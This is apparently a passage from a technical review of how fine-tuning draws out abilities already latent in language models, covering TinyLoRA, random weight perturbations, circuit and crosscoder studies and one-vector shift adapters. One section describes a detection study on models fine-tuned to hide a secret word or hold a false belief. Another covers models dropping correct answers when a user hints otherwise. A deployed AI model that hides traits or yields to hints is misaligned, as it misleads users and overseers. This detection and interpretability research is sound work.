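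Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds a certain number of bits per trained parameter, about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. The elicitation threshold is puzzling because an adapter that can store 2 bits per parameter is far from full at 0.1. Perhaps a small adapter fails at elicitation because none of the changes it can make is in the right direction, even when it has capacity left, but Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

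### Thirteen parameters

EDL as they define it covers only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the smallest updates so far come from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary LoRA can't get very small, because even at rank 1 it needs two full-length vectors for every matrix, or about 3 million parameters for Llama 3 8B. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, builds the vectors out of the frozen weights instead.

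It starts with the singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest pairs of each matrix W and adds a change built from them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ, with R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ

For an input x, Vᵀx is two numbers that measure how far x points along the two input directions. The 2 by 2 matrix R mixes these numbers, Σ rescales the results by the strengths of the two pairs, and U turns them into a full-length vector along the two output directions. U, Σ and V all come from W, and the matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ.

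Several matrices can share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 196 matrices, so 13 parameters would fit if groups of up to 16 matrices each shared one number. Each number would then set only the strength and sign of a change whose form was random from the start. Almost every entry in the 196 matrices still changes, and the effect still depends on the input, unlike that of an adapter that always adds the same vector. But anyone who has the base model and the random seed can rebuild the whole update from 26 bytes.

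Morris and colleagues trained these numbers with reinforcement learning on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, rewarding each exactly correct answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

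They attribute the difference to what the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains wording, layout and a choice of steps as well as the mathematics, and SFT treats every token as equally important. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. With four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, that is at most 90,000 bits. An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers can store at most 208 bits.

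However, the comparison varies more than the amount of information, because SFT used solutions that the model hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this could matter, and a later experiment suggests that it does. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a large adapter with reinforcement learning. They then trained a TinyLoRA version on its own answers, using the larger model's probabilities to guide every token. On mathematics, this gave rewards 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Guidance on every token provides much more information than one reward per answer, so the amount of information can't be the only reason SFT needs larger updates.

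Zhu and colleagues also extended the result to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. Across these tasks and mathematics, their compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the larger adapters. Those percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because they include accuracy the base model already had.

They were mainly interested in a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. If an update takes C bits to write down and m problems went into training, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on new problems from the same source is lower than the training accuracy by at most about

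√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

provided that the training accuracy is an average over many attempts per problem. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this comes to about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. An update that small can't have memorised the training set. For an ordinary adapter the formula gives no useful limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a compressed size of 1,974,975 bits for one at rank 4, which would allow a drop of more than 900 points.

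The guarantee assumes that the base model hadn't already seen the training problems. That can't be taken for granted with Qwen.

### What the model could do before training

The 13-parameter result started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained, so it doesn't show a model learning to reason from scratch. It's also unclear how well that model could solve the problems with a good prompt. In the experiment above, it started at 76%. Morris and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with harder training problems and a different prompt template. There, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8%. On that baseline the gain is under 4 points instead of 15, so a better prompt might have produced most of the headline improvement.

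The gains on harder tests are more impressive. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) from 64.6% to 74.6%, and on AMC23 (contest questions) from 30.0% to 54.5%. The average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of that gain. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mostly had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

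The model may also have seen the tests. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining, which would help explain why it needs about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to reach the same score. Contamination wouldn't weaken the case that the base weights hold what the adapter brought out, but the ability would then be remembering published problems, which is much narrower than solving new ones.

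Other model families respond less well. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that TinyLoRA with at most four numbers in v changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by no more than 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH-500. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points. The two models may have learned something new when the larger adapter was trained, or the ability may have been latent but out of reach of TinyLoRA's random directions. A tiny update that works is therefore good evidence of a latent ability, but one that fails is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

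Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the size of the gain depended on how the researchers sampled the answers. TinyLoRA kept much of LoRA's gain in average accuracy over four random samples. When the model always output the most likely token, it started from a higher score and had less room to improve. Part of the gain may therefore have come from bringing random samples up to the accuracy the model already had without random sampling.

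### Random changes to the weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to every weight of a model and tested the result, repeating this thousands of times without gradient training. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of random changes that improved a task grew steadily with model size. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt others, so they describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task specialists.

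RandOpt tests up to 5,000 random changes to a pretrained model on a small set of examples, keeps the 50 best versions and answers each new question by a vote among them. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute, although the reinforcement-learning models had only one attempt per question. On networks without pretraining it achieved almost nothing. Because random seeds can regenerate the changes, the only information training adds is which 50 of the 5,000 to keep, which takes about 400 bits to record.

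Much of the improvement again came from formatting. RandOpt brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7% on GSM8K. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Those figures imply a starting score of about 56% under strict marking, but elsewhere Gan and Isola give the same model 79.8%. The size of the gain depends on which baseline is used, so it is worth checking the baseline in these papers.

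In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced these results in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and showed that the gains don't depend on changing the weights. They left the model frozen and added a random number to the score of each token in its vocabulary. Each set of numbers stayed the same for every question and at every step, so one version of the model might slightly favour "so" and another "wait". They then selected and voted as before. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random weight changes with the same number of tries raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 tries each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three.

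In Dufour and colleagues' explanation, a small change to the weights affects the answer only through the token scores, and to a good approximation it just shifts them. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, this approximation predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise in the weights changed the model's top choice of token. The random changes may therefore help mainly by producing varied answers for selection and voting to choose from. This makes the gains weak evidence for a thicket of specialists near the pretrained weights, though one could still exist, particularly in models larger than the 7 billion parameters tested.

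Their result is stronger evidence of what a base model holds than the one it replaces, because nothing inside the model changed. The most informative comparison is with ordinary random sampling followed by a majority vote, which uses no examples of the task and took OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to 77.7% on MATH-500. Whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond what such sampling can reach is a separate dispute. Voting was less reliable on weaker models, where selection helped by discarding bad versions. Voting also takes 50 attempts per question and works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so it would be of little use for writing an essay.

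## What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

The size of an update limits how much information training can have added, but it doesn't show what that information does inside the network. A small update could switch on a circuit that pretraining built, or it could join a few existing parts into something new. Researchers have to compare the network's internals before and after fine-tuning to tell which happened.

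### Pruning, probing and patching

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which transform the information at each token. Each head and neuron takes a running vector of activations as input and adds its output to that vector.

Pruning means removing parts of the model, such as neurons, and testing it again. If an old ability returns after a few neurons are removed, those neurons were suppressing it. Probing, which Laubrock used on true and false statements, can show that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it.

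Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an attention head's output. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves the head's output, and substitutes it for the head's output on a different input. If the answer changes to match the first input, the head carries information that the answer depends on. The saved output can also come from another model, such as a fine-tuned version of the same network.

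### Wrappers around a counting ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied such tools to small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They used the compiler Tracr to write a counting program directly into the weights of some models, and trained others to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar.

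Jain and colleagues define a capability by what a layer contains. Each input has an instruction and some data, x_d. If the instruction is to count the a's and the data is "abcab", the capability is a function f that turns "abcab" into 2. A model has the capability if, for every input with that instruction, a linear readout of some layer gives the correct f(x_d), whatever the model finally answers. They call this an idealisation, since few real capabilities work on every input. The definition requires much less of the model's behaviour than those based on a budget, so a model that represents the truth but answers wrongly comes close to having the capability.

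Fine-tuning may then add a further step g, so that the model computes g(f(x_d)). The old capability f is *strongly relevant* to the new task if this gives correct answers across the whole task, and *weakly relevant* if it does so only on the kind of examples in the training set. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant. Spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant, because they often appear in bad reviews but also in phrases like "not bad".

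In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained models to count a's, with either few or many examples of counting b's, and then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one. Models that had seen few examples of counting b's in pretraining took this shortcut and failed on strings where it didn't work. Models that had seen many mostly avoided it, provided that some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

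Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". When they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and reduced accuracy on the new task. Probes could still read the number of a's from most of the fine-tuned models. The count became harder to read only when a model with little practice on b's was fine-tuned at a tenth of the pretraining rate.

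They also trained the models to count a's again. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the old ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps where it was strongly relevant. Where it was weakly relevant, revival took about 3,000 steps. A control that had learned to count only b's in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. The fastest revivals came from the strongly relevant cases, where the model had mostly strengthened an ability it could use as it was. With a true wrapper, revival took only about a third fewer steps than the control, though people often cite the study for the claim that wrapped abilities return almost at once.

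Jain and colleagues found a similar result on more natural text. They trained small models to write children's stories with particular features, then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of stories had a twist. Thirty steps of retraining raised the share to 56%. A control that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with twists in 81% of its stories, compared with 75% for the model that had seen them in pretraining.

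### How long an unused ability lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* how long such abilities survive if fine-tuning continues. They pretrained models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three but could still interpret them. Swapping one into the context barely changed the models' activations, and they still predicted the next token well. This understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

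Luo and colleagues explain the gap between losing the old behaviour and losing the understanding behind it by two kinds of movement in the weights. A steady push in one direction, which removes the behaviour, moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. Random pushes, which erode the understanding, partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. Covering a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps with steady pushes and (D/η)² with random ones. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour should take 10 times as many steps to disappear and the understanding 100 times as many. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the loss.

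They found a similar order in a small model that had learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. Before they deteriorated, the model recovered French as soon as French text returned to the training data. The evidence for larger models is weaker, because two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the same separation only in some cases.

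These experiments suggest that Jain's result applies only to moderate fine-tuning. Enough training can actually remove an unused ability. An adapter protects the base model from this loss, however long training lasts, because the base weights stay frozen.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Jain's models were tiny and mostly artificial. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models had to keep track of objects in seven boxes. After reading "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on, they had to complete "Box F contains the". Two of the versions were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet they were much better at this than the original.

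Prakash and colleagues first located the circuit in Llama-7B by patching the paths between heads to find those that affected the answer most. They found 72 attention heads in four groups. One group gathers information about how the text is laid out, a second works out the position of the right object, a third passes that position on, and the last uses it to fetch the object. So the model finds "apple" mainly by its position in the list.

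They then tested the same 72 heads in every version, replacing the output of every other head with its average. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

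The fine-tuned models still use the original circuit. Prakash and colleagues report that it recovers 89% of Goat's accuracy, but Llama-7B already had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning. Goat gained 16 points over Llama-7B, and the circuit's 72 heads alone account for about 7 of them. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original heads.

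To locate the improvement, they copied head outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both read the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot. Since the copied outputs worked in Llama-7B, the two networks evidently still use compatible internal representations. But these outputs came from the fine-tuned model's larger circuit and also reflect changes in earlier layers. The experiment therefore shows the step at which the improvement appears, which may not be where the weights changed most.

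### Same parts, new connections

Llama-7B could already track the boxes fairly well compared with guessing, which would have been right 14% of the time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that fine-tuning is bound to look like enhancement when the model can already do the task. They chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that their models did badly at, including sums, number sequences and least common multiples. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 16% to 40% of the problems, depending on the type. With rank-32 LoRA adapters, it solved 81% to 99%.

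Wang and colleagues traced the circuit at successive checkpoints. They treated the network as a graph, with heads and blocks of neurons as nodes and the connections between them as edges. For each edge, they estimated how much the model's output would change if the edge carried information from an altered problem, such as one with a minus sign instead of a plus. They defined the circuit as the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effects.

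From one checkpoint to the next, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that changed. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers stayed nearly the same. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits by reconnecting existing parts, in contrast to the finding that fine-tuning only adds a few components to an old circuit.

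The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because a node can count as unchanged even when most of its edges change. A network with 400 nodes has up to about 80,000 possible edges. If the circuit keeps 4,000 of them, the average node has 20, and 19 of those could be replaced without the node counting as changed. Almost any reshuffling would therefore change the edges more than the nodes. The contrast with Prakash and colleagues is also less sharp than it seems, because their comparison kept or removed whole heads and so would have missed most changes in how the heads connect.

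The connection behind a "new" edge existed before fine-tuning, since every part of a transformer can read the output of all earlier layers. Fine-tuning only made it important enough to enter the top 5%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning tends to concentrate influence on fewer edges and roughly halves the size of the circuit found afterwards. Some edges may therefore enter or leave the top 5% because influence has become more concentrated. In the entity-tracking study, however, the circuits more than doubled in size, which suggests that circuit size depends a good deal on the task and the search method.

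A more basic worry is that circuit maps may not single out the parts of a model that matter for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), disabling the supposed circuit for a multiple-choice task in OLMo-2-1B cut accuracy from over 90% to about 30%, but disabling an equally large random set of parts cut it to between 38% and 63%. With a smaller circuit, the random set did just as much harm. Another circuit, for working out which person in a sentence receives something, mattered a great deal until the end of the main pretraining stage and much less after about 51 billion further tokens. That is far more data than most fine-tuning uses, but the result shows that a model can keep an ability and stop relying on the circuit behind it.

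Wang and colleagues have some practical support for their map. They gave higher-rank adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most and lower-rank adapters to the rest. The model then scored 82.7% on sums with numbers up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random, so the changes in the edges seem to mark places where training matters.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides better evidence that post-training redirects information. It examines why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to their output without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. The heads were already active before alignment, since most base models also followed hints in plain text. When the researchers replaced the query and output weights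 of these heads in an aligned model with the base model's, the aligned model still abandoned correct answers about as often as before.

In chat format, the base models seldom gave correct answers, so they had few to abandon. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers in response to hints about as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The same eight heads accounted for more than half of these switches. Here the training seems to have inadvertently connected an existing circuit to a new format.

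Gupta and colleagues also compared checkpoints before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, which changes where information flows without changing any weights. For suggested answers, this moved the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Similar swaps in random layers had much less effect once the researchers excluded a layer containing one of the main heads, which they did only after their first set of controls had failed in one of the two models. These results are for multiple-choice questions, and the circuit played only a modest part in free-form answers.

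Gupta and Gupta (2026) found in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* that supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning both made the model better at following the evidence in a prompt, largely through the attention heads it already used for this before tuning.

The claim that fine-tuning only reweights existing parts therefore still holds, but it doesn't show that an ability was already there, because all training reweights existing parts. A transformer with random weights has the same heads, neurons and possible connections as a trained one, and pretraining turns it into a language model by changing the strengths of those connections. A model can therefore learn something completely new by reweighting the parts it has. The entity-tracking study is good evidence of a latent ability because the parts were already working together on the task before fine-tuning.

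Nobody has shown this for the arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues found circuits in the untuned models that reproduced the models' behaviour well, but that behaviour was mostly wrong answers. Pretraining had probably supplied useful parts, such as representations of numbers, since the early layers hardly changed and a rank-2 adapter was enough to raise accuracy on sums up to 300 from 18% to 73%. Detaching that adapter would leave the parts in place but remove the connections that made them work together. A circuit map can't show how hard it would be to restore those connections.

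### Shared and new features

Circuit studies start from a task that somebody has chosen. A crosscoder instead looks for differences between two models without being told where to look. It learns a large dictionary of features and describes each pair of activations, one from each model reading the same text, as a sum of a few of them:

h_base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …
h_tuned ≈ f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …

The strength fⱼ of feature j is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction for it, bⱼ or tⱼ. The usual test compares the lengths of the two directions:

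R = |tⱼ| / (|tⱼ| + |bⱼ|)

A feature with R near 0.5 is about equally important in both models. If R is near 1, the base model does not use the feature, which suggests that fine-tuning produced it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many such features only appear to be exclusive to the chat model. The original crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of every direction. If a feature is present but weak in the base model, shrinking bⱼ to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also use different features for the same concept in the two models. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original method classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model. A version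 that keeps only the strongest features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided this mistake.

The features that remained were easy to interpret. Some responded to requests the model should refuse, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. Adding the more chat-specific half of these features to the base model's activations, and running the result through the chat model's later layers, closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of an answer. Adding the less chat-specific half closed 6% of the gap.

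About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. This is consistent with the finding that a few chat examples can connect an old circuit to the chat format, but doesn't prove it. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires in different places. This is the most important distinction for understanding what an adapter leaves behind.

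The crosscoder also has the opposite bias, toward shared features, and can miss new ones, because one dictionary has to describe both models and a shared feature helps describe both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) demonstrated this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Every type of crosscoder tested learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of them, but it usually also produced more false alarms, including shared concepts wrongly labelled as exclusive.

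Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because the features that matter may be small and rarely active. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves, and prevented shared features from contributing to the predicted difference. They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have one odd trait, such as believing a false fact about baking or hiding a secret word. It found a feature that influenced the trait in all ten models, while older designs found one in at most six. When the two models were identical, every feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506 on the scale above, so the method doesn't seem to report differences that aren't there.

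If nearly all the features in an older crosscoder are shared between the base and fine-tuned models, that is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing. In several of the ten cases, Kassem and colleagues also made the base model show the trait by adding the feature's direction to its activations.

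## Updates that act as a single direction

The fixed direction that Kassem and colleagues added to a base model's activations is a steering vector. Adding one is about the simplest change that fine-tuning could make inside a network. If an adapter did little more than this, the base model would have to supply everything that differs from one input to the next. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested how far ordinary LoRA adapters behave this way.

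### The common part and the rest

Let z be the vector that an adapted matrix receives and μ its average over many inputs. The adapter's contribution then splits into two parts:

BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

The term BAμ is the same for every input. The other term varies with the input and averages to zero. If an adapter added (10, 1) for one question and (10, −1) for another, the common part would be (10, 0), and the rest would be (0, 1) for the first question and (0, −1) for the second.

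Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of these are tasks with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice science questions. The other nine are behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input. On the tasks, an adapter changed the activations in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the common direction (1 would mean the same direction). Much of this similarity does not depend on training, since an adapter with random, untrained weights scored 0.84. Activations in a language model probably have so much in common that almost any matrix turns them into similar vectors.

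The better evidence comes from testing the constant and varying parts of trained adapters separately. When the researchers replaced BAz with BAμ in every adapted matrix, so that each added the same vector whatever the input, the adapters kept 85% of their accuracy gain on the tasks. But when they removed BAμ and kept only the part that varies with the input, the adapters still kept 61% of the gain.

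These figures add up to 146%, when they would add up to about 100% if the two parts produced separate gains, so either part alone can produce much of the same gain. For example, if a multiple-choice question needs the right option's score to rise by 1, and an adapter raises it by 2 through the common part and 1 through the rest, the model still answers correctly when either part is removed.

The figures also depend on where the researchers measured μ. They normally used the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, the common part alone kept 70% of the gain and the rest alone kept 93%, the reverse of the order at the last token. Two other ways of removing the common part left 84% and 75% of the gain. The experiments therefore show that a constant vector is enough for most of the gain on these tasks, but they don't show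 that LoRA depends on one.

### One trained vector per layer

If a constant vector is enough, training one directly should work. Gröger and colleagues did this with a "shift adapter", which adds a separate trained vector to each layer's output, the same for every input and token. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers, so its shift adapter has 43,008 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the model's rank-8 LoRA adapter.

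Averaged over the 18 models and 17 tasks, the shift adapter scored 0.746 and LoRA 0.745, while the base models scored 0.620. The two adapters also tended to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one adapter got right, the other adapter also got a median of 82% right, compared with 51% expected by chance. Full fine-tuning scored only 0.718 with the same number of training steps, which probably reflects the training set-up more than the limits of full fine-tuning.

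The shift adapter adds the same vector for every question, but later layers combine that vector with activations that depend on the input, so it may change the answer to one question and not another. Even TinyLoRA's 13 parameters control changes that multiply the input, so in this respect the shift adapter is the stricter test of what the frozen weights can do.

Gröger and colleagues made up six rules that assign one of three answers to a list of invented words. Before training any adapters, they fitted linear probes to the frozen models' activations. A shift adapter could learn a rule when a probe could recover the right answer, as with rules based on the first letter or the number of words. When the probe stayed near chance, as with the number of vowels, so did the shift adapter. A rank-64 LoRA adapter did better on the vowel rule, scoring 0.52 and 0.55 on two models, where chance is 0.33.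 LoRA can evidently compute some things that the base model's activations don't already contain, at least not in a form a linear probe can read.

A shift adapter's failure doesn't prove that the base model lacks the ability. Gröger and colleagues also trained adapters on early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, using 160 example answers for each. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of the scripts and the shift adapter with only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41. The researchers conclude that the ability formed between the two checkpoints. But 160 answers are very few for teaching a language, so the earlier checkpoint may already have had much of what the task required, in a form that no single direction could bring out. Or the LoRA adapters may have taught it little, since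 the test checked only that answers used the right script and weren't too short or repetitive, not that they made sense.

Even when a direction exists, it can be hard to find. Three standard methods build steering vectors from a model's activations without training them. On the nine behaviours, the best of these vectors averaged 0.17, compared with 0.68 for the shift adapter. Training doesn't need much data, though. On behaviours such as answering in French or talking like a pirate, a shift adapter trained on eight examples achieved 59% of the gain of one trained on 80.

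### Ciphers and lookup tables

Two of the nine behaviours depend on arbitrary rules that no base model could know. In the cipher task, the model replaces the first letter of the input according to a random substitution. In the lookup task, it answers with the word that a random 26-entry table assigns to that letter. The common part of a LoRA adapter kept 64% of the gain on the lookup task, the least of any benchmark, and 84% on the cipher, about as much as on ordinary tasks.

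Gröger and colleagues found that shift adapters learned both tasks, even though they train only a single vector per layer. They did about as well as LoRA in a test on five models, but in another comparison on all 18 they gained 0.68 to LoRA's 0.87. This works because the base model can already look things up. The trained vectors replace the table, and the frozen layers find the entry for the letter.

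The researchers separated the instruction to look something up from the entries themselves. They trained 24 shift adapters on 24 different tables and averaged them, which largely cancelled out the entries and left the instruction. With this average alone, the model invented an entry in 98% of its answers. The researchers then trained another set of vectors on the entries of a new table. The model wrote ordinary text with these vectors alone, but returned the new table's entries when the researchers added the average. When they swapped in the vectors for another table, 99% of the answers came from that table.

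A shift adapter can hold about 200 entries. When trained on a table of 500, it got only 115 right, whereas even a rank-1 LoRA adapter got about 95% of the 500 right. At that size, the common part of a LoRA adapter kept 14% of the gain, so most of the entries must have been stored in the part that varies with the input.

So an update can act as a single direction and still teach the model something new. Detaching such an adapter would remove the table but leave the model's ability to use one. To distinguish teaching from unlocking a latent capability, Gröger and colleagues propose testing inputs that were not in the training data. With a shift adapter trained on eight of the 26 letters, the model answered 28% of prompts beginning with those letters and 0.1% of the others. For behaviours such as answering in French, most of the gain carried over to new prompts.

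This works for tables of unrelated entries, but it can miss other things an adapter teaches. Suppose an adapter teaches a model to label every sports article "7". The model will also do this for sports articles it has never seen, because it could already recognise sports, but it couldn't have known the code without the adapter.

### How much of the gain is answer format

Several of the 17 tasks are similar to that example. In all of them the model has to give a label or pick one of several options, and the gains were largest where it had to sort articles by topic.

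| Task | Base model | Shift adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (article topics) | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| AG News (article topics) | 0.638 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence ending) | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in 14 subjects) | 0.308 | 0.423 | 0.431 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.508 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.916 |

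The two topic tasks account for over a third of the shift adapter's total gain across all 17 tasks. MedMCQA and the three school-science tests together account for less than 5%. The models probably learned which labels the dataset uses and how it distinguishes between them, since one vector per layer could hardly have taught them to tell what the articles were about.

Fourteen of the 18 models were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had already trained them to follow requests, and another had been through the supervised part of that training. For behaviours like talking like a pirate, the example answers came from the same model with an instruction to talk like a pirate, so the ability was there by design and the adapter only had to replace the instruction. The three models with no instruction tuning are therefore the most informative. On the 17 tasks, they too scored about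 the same with the shift adapter (0.748) as with LoRA (0.743), up from 0.592 without an adapter. This means instruction tuning doesn't explain why one vector is enough, but these models also had the most to learn about answering in the expected form.

Learning the answer format probably does not explain all of LoRA's gain. On four of the tasks, Gröger and colleagues put four worked examples with balanced labels in the prompt. The examples should have shown the models what kind of answer to give, but they raised accuracy by only 7 points on average, compared with 17 for LoRA.

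In mathematics, format can make an even larger difference. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.6% to 73.8%, close to the 78.9% from full fine-tuning. But they counted an answer only if the model put it in a box. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) got 51.9% from the same model without training it, using a plain question-and-answer prompt and a language model as the grader. The two tests also sampled answers differently, but based on these figures, about 50 of the 73 points may have come from the format.

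Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at just the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it can only change how likely each token is. The vector closed over half the gap to full training on six mathematics tests, mainly by making the model more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. "To" presumably leads to a phrase like "To solve this problem, we first", after which the model works through the steps. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the favoured word was "Step".

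A gain from format is consistent with a latent ability. The base model's unchanged weights did all the mathematics that came after "To", and anyone who has the base model can type that word. But because the gain came from format, the adapter contributed less than the benchmark gain suggests.

### A direction for backtracking

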